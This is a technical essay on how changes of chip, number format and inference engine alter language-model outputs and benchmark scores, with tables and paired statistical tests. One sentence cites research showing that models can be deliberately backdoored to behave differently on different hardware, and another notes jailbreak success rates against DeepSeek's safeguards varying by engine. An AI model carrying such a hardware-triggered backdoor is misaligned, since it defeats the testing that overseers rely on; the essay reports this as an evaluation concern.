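| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 70.8% | 6.0% | 99 |
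| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 83.6% | 18.3% | 204 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME24 | 100% | 0% | 204 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 99.5% | 20.1% | 131 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | GSM8K | 88.9% | 19.1% | 104 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | MATH500 | 93.0% | 25.4% | 189 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | AIME24 | 100% | 0% | 208 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 100% | 12.7% | 145 |

Between 31% and 100% of problems gave different text on at least one pair of chips, while 0 to 25% of comparisons between seeds differed. Comparing these two ranges exaggerates the effect of the chip, because a problem counts toward the first if any of its nine comparisons differs (three pairs of chips with three seeds each), whereas each comparison counts separately toward the second. If each comparison had an independent 20% chance of differing, about 87% of problems would have at least one difference among nine.

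The AIME24 results for Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B are clearer. On any one chip, each model produced the same text with all three seeds, but its outputs diverged between chips on every problem. The likely cause is therefore the change of chip, together with the kernels that the software selects for it.

When the software calculated in FP32, at most 0.51% of problems diverged between chips, and seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark had no divergence. Divergence was rarer than in BF16, which fits the prediction for a smaller shift. The median margin at the first flip also fell, from 0.125 nats in BF16 to less than 0.0001 in FP32.

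A difference in the prompt can look like a hardware effect. Llama-3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so runs on different dates start from different text. Cooper and colleagues saw apparent divergence between chips of up to 37.6% from the date alone, in runs that otherwise matched. They fixed the date for the results above.

### Why long reasoning is most exposed

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers, often over thousands of tokens, and any of them can flip. When the probability p of a flip at each token is 0.003, half of all answers have diverged after about 220 tokens, so a long chain of reasoning has almost no chance of staying the same.

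Reasoning text also seems to contain more near-ties, perhaps because several next steps or phrasings can be about equally good when a model works through a problem. Du and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models of the same size. The reasoning models had margins below the study's threshold 1.7 times as often, and the share of prompts that produced identical text in BF16 and FP16 was 10 to 15 percentage points lower.

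An early flip also leaves more text in which the answers can diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, the length of a reasoning model's answers to the same AIME'24 problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the combinations. The figure for a non-reasoning model of similar size was 211 tokens, but its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, while the reasoning model's limit was 32,768.

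Different text doesn't always lead to a different result. Du and colleagues found that one model's BF16 and FP16 answers to a set of programming problems had identical text only 26% of the time, but the same pass-or-fail result 98% of the time.

### What random sampling changes

At a temperature above zero, the model samples each token at random, so a small shift in the scores changes the tokens' probabilities only slightly. If two tokens are tied on the old chip, each has a 50% chance. At a temperature of 1, a shift of 0.063 nats between them changes the chances to about 51.6% and 48.4%. With greedy decoding, the same shift could switch the model from always choosing one token to always choosing the other.

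Fu and colleagues measured how much rounding changes token probabilities. They ran four models on three NVIDIA chips and a Huawei Ascend 910, and repeated each test question 50 times alongside varying sets of other requests. The logits varied by similar amounts across the whole probability range, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. With two candidate tokens, a small shift Δ in the difference between their logits changes a probability q by about q(1 − q)Δ. A shift of 0.063 changes the probability by about 1.6 percentage points at q = 0.5 but only 0.06 points at q = 0.99.

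The variation was nearly the same on all four chips. However, Fu and colleagues compared runs only on the same chip, so their results show which tokens are sensitive to rounding but would not show a constant difference between two chips.

A fixed seed does not guarantee the same text with either the interval method described earlier or the Gumbel-max method, which most modern inference engines use, according to *DiFR* (2025). At a temperature of 1, the engine adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and takes the token with the highest total. This gives every token the same probability as ordinary sampling. If both chips use the same random numbers, they can choose different tokens only when the two highest totals are within twice the largest logit change of each other (Fanucci and El Hassani, *Gumbel Substitution*, 2026). The comparison of margin and shift therefore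 still applies once the random numbers are added to the logits.

Fanucci and El Hassani run a network that pays independent operators to generate text for training a model. In laboratory tests, they compared the tokens that honest machines chose with those that the trainer's own software would have chosen with the same random numbers. At positions where no token had a probability of 99% or more, the choices differed 0.9 to 1.6% of the time. The rate was higher with the interval method, at 2.2 to 3.7%, because a small change in one token's probability moves the intervals of all the tokens after it. At a rate of 1.55%, an answer with 200 such positions has about a 96% chance of at least one different token.

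The distribution of answers over many samples largely stays the same when the chip changes. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models chose numbers on two machines running different software, an NVIDIA GPU using BF16 and a Mac Mini using FP16. The most frequent number was the same on both machines in 96.2% of 3,715 conditions.

Agreement was lowest at a temperature of 0.1 (93.2%) and highest at 0.8 (97.8%). This fits the formula for token probabilities, which divides the logits by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a shift of 0.063 nats becomes 0.63 nats, enough to turn an even choice into 65% against 35%. With greedy decoding, the two machines agreed in 117 of 125 conditions, but where they disagreed, one machine could give one number every time and the other a different number every time.

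## Does a change of chip move benchmark scores?

Changes in a model's text do not always change its score, because most benchmarks count only whether the final answer is right. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 1,000 questions using old chips, then repeats the test on new ones. On the new chips, the model gets 40 questions wrong that it previously got right, and 36 right that it previously got wrong. Although 76 results changed, the score fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The laboratory wants to know whether this drop happened by chance in these two runs or would recur.

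A different batch size or kernel can change how the model's calculations are rounded, which can lead it to a different chain of reasoning and change whether it answers a hard question correctly. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly on the old chip, taken over these rounding differences, and let q be the same probability on the new chip. If p and q have the same average over all questions, the change of chip adds only noise, so single runs may score higher or lower but the expected score stays the same. If the averages differ, the change of chip causes a systematic shift in scores. More questions or more runs reduce the noise, but they don't remove the shift and only measure it more precisely.

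If a change of chip adds only noise, even a strong model gains as many right answers as it loses, on average. If a question has the same chance p of being answered correctly on either chip, and the two runs are independent, the chance that only the old run is right is p(1 − p), and so is the chance that only the new run is right. A model that solves 90% of the questions has more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix, but each right answer is less likely to change.

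### Scores under twelve configurations

To measure how much scores vary, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under all twelve combinations of chip type (A100 or L40S), number of chips (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the twelve configurations, in percentage points. The first two models are reasoning models.

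| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

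On three sets of programming problems, the standard deviations were between 0.4 and 2.3 points in BF16 and below 0.8 in FP32.

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. MATH500 has 500 problems, so its standard deviation would be about a quarter as large even if every answer were equally unstable, because independent gains and losses partly cancel. For the same model, the standard deviation on MATH500 was about one point, or five problems.

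FP32 removed the spread on AIME'24, but a score that repeats exactly can still be unrepresentative. In FP32, the first model solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) in all six A100 configurations. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.7, the model was right about 54% of the time. Greedy decoding may explain part of that gap, since it can make a reasoning model worse. But a single greedy run also follows only one chain of reasoning per problem, which may happen to succeed or fail, and FP32 reproduces that result.

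Averaging over many sampled answers also stabilises the score. For the same model in BF16 and the same six A100 configurations, the standard deviation was 5.4 points with greedy decoding, 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Yuan and colleagues ran the sampling tests only on A100s, so these figures cover changes in batch size and number of chips, but not in the type of chip.

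### How much of the spread comes from the chip?

The twelve configurations differ in chip count and batch size as well as chip type. On A100s alone, the first model solved 11 AIME'24 problems in one BF16 configuration (two chips, batch size 32) and 16 in another (four chips, batch size 16). A laboratory could therefore see a difference of five problems without replacing any chip.

The appendix gives separate standard deviations for the six A100 runs (5.44 points) and the six L40S runs (11.81 points), which is enough to estimate the effect of chip type.

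1. The squared deviations of all twelve scores from their common average add up to 11 × 9.15², or about 921.
2. The squared deviations from each chip's own average add up to 5 × (5.44² + 11.81²), or about 845.
3. The remaining 76, about 8% of the total, comes from the gap between the two averages.
4. With six runs on each chip, that remainder equals three times the square of the gap, so the gap is about 5.0 points.

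The standard error of the gap is √((5.44² + 11.81²)/6), or 5.3 points. A gap of 5.0 ± 5.3 points is compatible with no effect and with an effect of ten points or more. The direction of the gap is unknown because the tables list individual scores only for the A100.

The same calculation for the other 19 combinations of model and benchmark also gives gaps of less than two standard errors. (These results correct two standard deviations in the appendix that seem to have a misplaced decimal point.) On MATH500 the first model's gap is 0.3 ± 0.6 points. Yuan and colleagues also found no clear trend in accuracy with chip type, number of chips or batch size. Their experiment is good evidence that a single greedy BF16 score on a short test is unstable, but not that A100s and L40Ss give different scores on average.

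### Chip changes on larger tests

Longer tests give a clearer answer. In the repeat from *What Does a Harness Repair?* mentioned earlier, switching between two chips of the same architecture changed the tokens in about 58% of the calls but moved no accuracy score by more than one percentage point. The repeat ran Qwen3-1.7B-Longevity, a small model tuned on data about ageing, first on an RTX 5090 and then on an RTX PRO 6000, with the same software, requests and questions. The questions came from three sets, with 3,942, 799 and 527 items in the main test.

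Two of 54 confidence intervals for the difference in accuracy excluded zero. Chance alone would produce two or three, since each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value. The study had 19 main endpoints for this model, each a verdict such as "this setting is not meaningfully worse than that one". The repeat covered nine of them, and all nine verdicts stayed the same.

The result applies narrowly because most of the questions were multiple choice, so the wording of a response could change without changing the chosen letter. The study also used a five-point margin for its verdicts, so a one-point change would not alter a verdict unless it was already close.

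The same study also compared two chips of the same type, after a shutdown forced a move from one RTX PRO 6000 to another partway through. The researchers reran 900 calls for each of three AI models on the replacement, and every token matched the first chip's output.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared chips from different generations and varied the inference engine. Their H100 results include the 16.6-point gap between engines mentioned at the start. They ran models in FP16 with greedy decoding, one request at a time. They repeated the GSM8K test for two models on an L40, a chip from the same generation as the L40S. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

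| Inference engine | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, L40 | Change | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, H100 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, L40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 84.23 | 83.93 | −0.30 | 78.47 | 78.01 | −0.46 |
| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 84.00 | −0.15 | 78.24 | 78.24 | 0.00 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 84.76 | +0.23 | 73.54 | 73.31 | −0.23 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 73.31 | −0.99 | 61.87 | 61.71 | −0.16 |
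| SGLang | 84.23 | 83.62 | −0.61 | 78.24 | 78.92 | +0.68 |

With the engine fixed, changing the chip changed the score by less than one point in all ten cases. On the L40, the choice of engine changed it by 11.45 points for one model and 17.21 for the other. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the largest change between chips, −0.99 points, amounts to 13 fewer correct answers. If one question in twenty changed between right and wrong, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.6 points, and none of the ten would be clearly distinguishable from noise. Seven of the differences are negative, but they aren't ten independent tests because the runs share the same questions and only two models.

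Rounding does not explain most of the large software gaps. By default, Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt and applied a penalty for repeated words. Removing the marker raised its GSM8K scores by 8.3 points for Llama and 7.4 for DeepSeek. In separate tests, turning off the penalty raised them by a further 1.7 and 11.7 points. LMDeploy added the same marker for DeepSeek, and removing it raised the score by 4.7 points.

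With the affected combinations excluded, scores on each chip differ by at most about 1.1 points for Llama and 0.9 for DeepSeek, which makes software differences about as small as chip differences. A laboratory that replaces its chips and its inference engine at the same time should therefore check the prompt and the decoding settings before it attributes a change in scores to the hardware. The same applies to safety tests, where the share of harmful prompts that got past DeepSeek's safeguards on the H100 varied by 8.9 points between engines.

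### When the shift is systematic

A change of number format is a stronger reason to expect scores to shift. In the E4M3 variant of FP8, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart, so a weight of 1.05 becomes 1 and stays at 1 for every question. Software usually rescales the weights first, which changes where the rounding falls but not how coarse it is. An operator who moves from A100s in BF16 to B200s in FP8 is in effect testing a slightly different model, and adding more questions will not average that difference away.

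A lower-precision number format does not always lower the score. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers on A100s in both BF16 and FP32, with 64 samples per problem on AIME'24 and four on MATH500. Their results are averaged here over the six configurations to compare the two formats.

| Model | Benchmark | FP32 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 54.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 90.8% | 90.7% |
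| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME'24 | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 83.8% | 84.8% |

BF16 was higher in two cases and lower in two, by at most 1.2 points, so there is no sign of a general loss. These results don't extend to the shorter formats, because the rounding steps of this FP8 variant are 16 times as coarse as those of BF16, and FP4 is coarser still. How much scores shift depends on the model and on how the software scales the numbers, so the laboratory has to measure the shift for each model it converts.

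Changing the chip can also shift scores a lot when the weights and the format stay the same. *Accuracy is not compatibility* (Ding and Qin, 2026) studied Evo 2, a family of models that predict DNA sequences instead of text. The software uses FP8 for some matrix multiplications, and its documentation lists a Hopper chip, such as the H100, as a requirement for three of the models. On an H100, the largest model, with 40 billion parameters, predicted the next letter of DNA correctly 91.7% of the time. On an RTX 5070 Ti, a consumer chip of the Blackwell generation, it was right 25.7% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four letters.

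Ding and Qin examined the first FP8 multiplication in the one-billion-parameter model, which also failed, and found that the newer chip was more accurate. The RTX 5070 Ti returned the correctly rounded result for 99.996% of the outputs, and the H100 for about 30%. The H100's FP8 unit keeps only 13 fractional bits and cuts off the rest, which pulled its results towards zero by about 1.4% in this multiplication.

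Ding and Qin tested whether that error mattered by changing the arithmetic of this one multiplication on the RTX 5070 Ti while keeping the same weights. The model passes its developers' test if its loss (average prediction error) is within 0.001 of 0.5020.

| Arithmetic in the first FP8 multiplication | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fractional bits, rest cut off (as on the H100) | 0.5027 | pass |
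| 14 bits | 0.5037 | narrow fail |
| 15 bits | 0.7163 | fail |
| 16 bits | 1.1406 | fail |
| 25 bits (as on the RTX 5070 Ti) | 1.2480 | fail |
| exact sum, then shrunk by 1.4% | 0.5027 | pass |

The last row suggests that the model depends on the shrinkage and not on the lost detail. To compare such a shift with noise, Ding and Qin replaced the difference that the new chip's arithmetic had made after the first block of the model with random changes of the same size. The loss stayed between 0.5023 and 0.5027 with five different random changes, but rose to 1.2488 with the real difference. An auditor who measured only the size of the numerical error could not have told these cases apart.

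On the RTX 5070 Ti, the large model also failed at a scientific task, separating harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful variant above a harmless one, was 0.868 on the H100 and 0.434 on the RTX 5070 Ti. Guessing would give 0.5. When Ding and Qin imitated the H100's arithmetic in the first FP8 multiplication alone, the score on the RTX 5070 Ti rose to 0.869.

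It is unclear how common such cases are. The seven-billion-parameter Evo 2 model passed on the new chips although it also uses FP8, and Ding and Qin tested no other family. They also did not test whether training on Hopper chips caused the dependence. They suggest an easy check, which is to rerun the model's own tests on the same chip but add the FP8 products in FP32. A model that fails depends on the rounding of its old hardware, though a pass doesn't rule this out.

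A fault in the software for a new platform can shift scores in the same way, because it affects the same kinds of input on every run. Repeating the test on the new chips would then reproduce the wrong score. Only a comparison with another platform, or with known correct outputs, would reveal the fault.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also be deliberately built to behave differently on different chips, so a test on one chip does not guarantee the same behavior on another.

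### A paired test for the old and new chips

A laboratory that still has both kinds of chip can run the same questions on each and compare the results question by question. Only the questions with different outcomes carry information about the change. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the old chip gets right, and c the number that only the new chip gets right. The difference in score, old minus new, is

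(b − c)/n

and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The formula follows from giving each question a value of 1 if the model answers it correctly only on the old chip, −1 if only on the new chip, and 0 otherwise. The average value is (b − c)/n and the average square is (b + c)/n. The variance of the values is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing that by n gives the variance of the average, and its square root is the standard error. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten separate ones.

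The table applies the formula to the example at the start of this section and to a test as short as AIME'24.

| | Long test | Short test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (n) | 1,000 | 30 |
| Only the old chip right (b) | 40 | 4 |
| Only the new chip right (c) | 36 | 2 |
| Difference, in points | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Standard error, in points | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 90% interval, in points | −1.0 to 1.8 | −6.6 to 19.9 |

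To test whether the chips give equivalent scores, the laboratory should choose a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, before it sees the results. With a margin of two points either way, the long test shows equivalence because the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. Such an interval leaves 5% on each side, so if the true difference were exactly two points, the laboratory would wrongly declare equivalence at most about 5% of the time.

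The short test is inconclusive because its interval includes both zero and a loss of 19 points. The formula is only approximate when just six questions change, but counting leads to the same conclusion, because six tosses of a fair coin split four to two or more unevenly 69% of the time. Finding no significant difference on such a test is therefore very weak evidence that the chips produce the same scores.

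Pairing helps because it removes the questions that the model gets right on both chips or wrong on both. Suppose the laboratory had kept only the two total scores, both near 80%, and treated them as separate samples of 1,000 questions. The standard error would be about 1.8 points instead of 0.9, and the interval would run from about −2.5 to 3.3, well outside the margin. Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a score for every question so that others can make paired comparisons.

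A benchmark's total score can also hide changes in individual answers. *JET* (2026) reports a test on a single RTX 4090 that changed only the programming interface, from NVIDIA's CUDA to Vulkan, which also works on other makers' chips. Of 570 answers, 16, 12 and 14 changed for three models, and gains and losses often cancelled out in the total. The interface can also expose hardware differences. With Vulkan, answers on an Intel Arc A770 differed from those on the RTX 4090 mainly because the Intel chip could not use one of the matrix functions.

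The length of the test limits how small a margin the laboratory can choose. If a share f of the questions changes and the chips are equivalent, the laboratory needs about 8.6 × f/m² questions to have an 80% chance of showing that equivalence, where m is the margin as a fraction. With f = 0.076, as in the long test, it needs about 1,600 questions for a two-point margin and 6,500 for a one-point margin. With 1,000 questions and a two-point margin, equivalent chips would pass only about half the time.

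*What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) describes a test with too narrow a margin. The developers allowed a loss of one point on 87 GSM8K questions, though each question is worth 1.15 points. On an RTX 5090, a faster approximate kernel changed the text of 29 answers and got 61 questions right instead of 64. This loss of 3.45 points, with a standard error of 2.56, failed the one-point rule. The standard error implies that only five questions changed between right and wrong, four of them for the worse. In a later run on the full benchmark, the kernel scored 0.76 points higher than the reference, with a standard error of 0.60. That run used a different GPU, batching and reference, so it isn't an exact repeat, but it doesn't support the apparent loss.

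If a laboratory cannot add questions to a short benchmark, it can sample many answers to each question on both chips and score each question by the share of correct answers. The standard error of the mean difference between the chips is then the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. Sampling many answers removes most of the random variation between runs. It doesn't make a set of 30 mathematics problems representative of others, so the result may still not hold for a different test.

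The laboratory should also run the benchmark twice on the old chips, with the batches arranged differently. If the answers from two A100 runs differ on 70 of 1,000 questions, then 76 differences between an A100 and a B200 are mostly ordinary variation that also occurs on the old chips. If the two A100 runs differ on only five, the new chip or its software caused most of the 76, even if gains and losses cancel and leave the score unchanged.

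## Which benchmarks also measure the speed of the chip?

The speed of the chip doesn't affect whether a model's answer to a mathematics question is right, but other evaluations depend on it. Some score a program by its running time, and some stop the model after a certain number of hours or dollars. In others, the task requires a particular chip, or the human results used for comparison were obtained on one. A new chip can change any of these scores even if it rounds numbers exactly as the old one did.

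Such a test can depend on two chips, the one that runs the model and the one that runs the programs the model writes. A faster first chip lets the model write more tokens before a deadline, and the speed of the second affects how long the programs take to run. Evaluators who send requests to a model over the internet, through its maker's API, control only the second chip.

### Scores that are running times

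Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, tested whether language models can write fast kernels. The model receives a piece of PyTorch code and writes a replacement that should compute the same result in less time. The 250 tasks consist of 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 whole networks (Level 3). The measure for each task is

speedup = running time of the PyTorch code / running time of the model's code

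The score is the percentage of tasks on which the new code gives matching outputs for five random inputs and has a speedup above a threshold, usually 1.

The main results come from an L40S. Level 1 results were similar on other chips, but Level 2 results varied more. Kernels written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, beat PyTorch on 36% of Level 2 problems on the L40S and on 47% on the A10G, an older Ampere chip. Timing noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because repeated timings of the same program varied by less than 3%. But the median speedup of correct Level 2 kernels was only slightly above 1, so many were close to the threshold for beating PyTorch, and a modest change in speedup could move several of them across it.

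The ratio changes because a new chip seldom speeds up both programs equally. Suppose the PyTorch code takes 2.0 milliseconds on the old chip and the model's kernel takes 1.6, a speedup of 1.25. On the new chip, the PyTorch code takes only 0.5 milliseconds because PyTorch's library has a kernel for the new matrix units. The model's kernel doesn't use those units and takes 0.8. It runs twice as fast as before, but its speedup over PyTorch has fallen to 0.63, so it no longer counts as a success.

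The ratio can also rise on a chip whose memory is slow relative to its arithmetic. A kernel that combines several operations reads and writes main memory less often, which helps most on such a chip. Ouyang and colleagues did not establish why R1's kernels did better on the A10G.

The choice of PyTorch baseline had a larger effect than the chip. On the same L40S, R1's Level 2 score ranged from 28% to 52%, depending on PyTorch's compiler settings. A laboratory that updates PyTorch for its new chips may therefore change the baseline through both the hardware and the software.

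The laboratory also has to decide whether to time the old kernels again or let the model write new ones. Timing the old kernels measures how well existing code performs on the new chip, not how well the model can write code for it. Even expert code can run inefficiently on a new chip. Ouyang and colleagues note that FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, lost 47% of its hardware utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that a program reaches) between the A100 and the H100. Programmers wrote a different algorithm, FlashAttention-3, for the H100.

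Later work separates results by chip. *LLM4LLM* (2026) has separate KernelBench lists for the A100 and the H100. CUDA-L1, an automated system for writing kernels, beat PyTorch on 98% of Level 2 problems on the A100 and 96% on the H100, but its mean speedup was 3.55 on the A100 and 6.64 on the H100. A few very fast kernels can heavily affect the mean. For another system on the H100, the ordinary mean was 10.2 and the geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight, was 2.6. The percentage of problems above a speedup threshold may therefore stay similar across chips when the mean does not, although R1's results show that the percentage can change too.

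*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) let the PyTorch baseline use TF32 and added hidden tests that catch incorrect shortcuts. The overall speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning they were slower on average. The hidden tests caught only a small set of kernels, which suggests that most of the drop came from the faster baseline. A laboratory that moved from V100s, which lack TF32, to A100s and let PyTorch use TF32 could therefore have seen an apparent success become a failure.

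Another approach replaces the PyTorch baseline with the chip's own limits. A roofline calculation gives the shortest time that the hardware allows:

shortest time = the larger of (operations / peak speed) and (bytes moved / memory speed)

Roofline-style scoring divides the shortest time that the chip's peak compute and memory bandwidth allow for a task by the measured time. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) uses this kind of scoring for Atrex-Bench, whose tasks come from real production traffic. NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench also measures how fully a kernel uses the hardware.

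This removes the dependence on PyTorch, but the score still depends on the chip. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, so the shortest possible time in BF16 is 0.44 milliseconds on an A100 and 0.061 milliseconds on a B200. A kernel that takes 0.88 milliseconds on the A100 scores 50%. If the same kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds on the B200, it runs more than four times as fast but scores only 31%.

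### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic uses a running-time test to track how well its models can speed up AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each new model receives code that trains a small AI model and rewrites it to run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic does not name the hardware or state whether it stayed the same, but it describes the comparison between models as like for like, which suggests a fixed set-up.

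If Anthropic timed the starting code and the rewritten code on the same chip, the chip's speed would largely cancel out of the ratio. If the starting time came from an older chip, the full difference in chip speed would count as the model's achievement. The increase from 3 to 52 is a factor of about 17, while the B200's peak BF16 speed is about seven times the A100's. Using a starting time from an older chip would therefore be unlikely to explain the whole increase, unless the newer code also used a shorter number format.

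Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved. A new chip can change this too, because code that kept an old chip busy may leave much of a faster one idle.

Such tests can also inform safety decisions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's pre-release tests, lists a kernels task and an LLM-training task among the tests of autonomy, each with a threshold. If a threshold is a speedup, a laboratory that changes its chips has to check whether the same speedup still represents the same level of skill.

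### Budgets in hours and dollars

A faster chip generates more tokens per hour, but the number it generates per dollar also depends on its price. Suppose an evaluator rents an old chip that costs $2 an hour and generates one million tokens an hour. A new chip costs $4 an hour and generates five million. The new chip generates five times as many tokens per hour and 2.5 times as many per dollar.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each attempt could use up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models resolved none.

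Astra spent about $15 an hour on these two solutions. At that rate, the $300 budget lasts 20 hours, so Astra would reach the 72-hour limit first only if it ran more than 3.6 times as slowly. On a chip twice as fast, Astra would use up the budget in 10 hours but write the same number of tokens, so it should get about the same score.

The dollar limit depends on API prices rather than the cost of the chip. Epoch AI meters spending at each model's standard API prices, according to the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). If a provider moves to cheaper chips but keeps its prices, the budget buys the same number of tokens. If it cuts its prices for commercial reasons, the budget buys more tokens even though the chips are the same.

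A pricing error in the Astra run shows the effect of a price change. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. The larger budget also allowed Astra to disprove a third conjecture, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom later removed that result from the score, but they could not fully undo the error because the model had access to its remaining budget and had paced its work by the wrong prices.

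Halving the price would have had much the same effect, raising the score from two conjectures to three with no change in the model. Astra's further attempts suggest that doubling the price would have pushed at least three of its six solutions to one conjecture, and all four of its solutions to another, above $300. It resolved the first in all six attempts, for $47 to $271, and the second in all four, for $154 to $249. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost of all attempts at over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The extra attempts raised the number of resolved conjectures from two to five.

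The recorded times can also illustrate the effect of doubling the speed under a hypothetical 24-hour time limit with no limit on spending. The table uses one successful attempt at each of the five conjectures. In the last column, a third of the time goes to tools such as the proof checker, which the new chip does not speed up.

| Conjecture | Recorded hours | All work twice as fast | Only the model twice as fast |
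|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 15 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 126 | 16 | 8 | 10.7 |
| 548 | 20 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 27 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 571 | 41 | 20.5 | 27.3 |
| Resolved within 24 hours | 3 of 68 | 5 of 68 | 4 of 68 |

The score rises from 4.4% to 7.4% if everything runs twice as fast, and to 5.9% if the tools do not. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because Astra failed in some other attempts at three of these conjectures. In general, if tools take a share f of the time and the model becomes s times as fast, the amount of work that fits into the limit grows by

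1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

With f = 1/3 and s = 2, the factor is 1.5. To predict the effect of a new chip, an evaluator therefore needs a record of how much time the model took and how much its tools took.

### Memory and processors in agentic tests

An agentic test gives the model a computer on which it can install software, write programs and run them over many steps. That computer's memory and ordinary processors can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six levels of resources. At the strictest level, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, while the most generous level had no cap.

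Success rates were 6 percentage points higher without a cap on resources than under the strictest cap. As the cap rose to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score stayed within the noise because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points and the success rate rose by almost 4, because the extra resources let the model use methods that would otherwise have failed. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python libraries. With little memory, the installation crashes before they write any of the solution.

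The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in existing software. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A single run would probably not reveal this difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) examined 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

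Anthropic's experiment did not change the AI chip, so it does not show how much replacing the chip would matter. But if the tools run on the same server as the model, a server with new chips may also have more memory and faster processors. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the API responded more slowly when it was busy. A faster or slower chip could have a similar effect on tests with time limits.

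### Tasks and human results tied to one chip

Some tasks cannot run on older hardware. *FastKernels* (2026) compares AI-written kernels with the software that companies use to serve their models. The main results come from a machine with eight B200s, and a second set repeats the end-to-end tests on eight H200s. One model, GLM-5.2, is missing from the second set because its kernels use NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit format, and need a Blackwell chip. An average over all models on the B200s therefore includes a model that the H200 average lacks, and a fair comparison has to leave GLM-5.2 out of the B200 average.

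Human results are harder to transfer to a new chip. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts in AI research and development. Anthropic also compares AI with humans in its training-code test, estimating that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4. If the chip changes, a speedup of 4 may no longer reflect the same amount of skill.

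Suppose an expert spent eight hours speeding up a training program on an H100, and an AI agent later does the same task on a B200. The running times are invented and given in seconds.

| Program | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 300 | 120 |
| Expert's code, written on the H100 | 75 | 40 |
| Agent's code, written on the B200 | not run | 36 |

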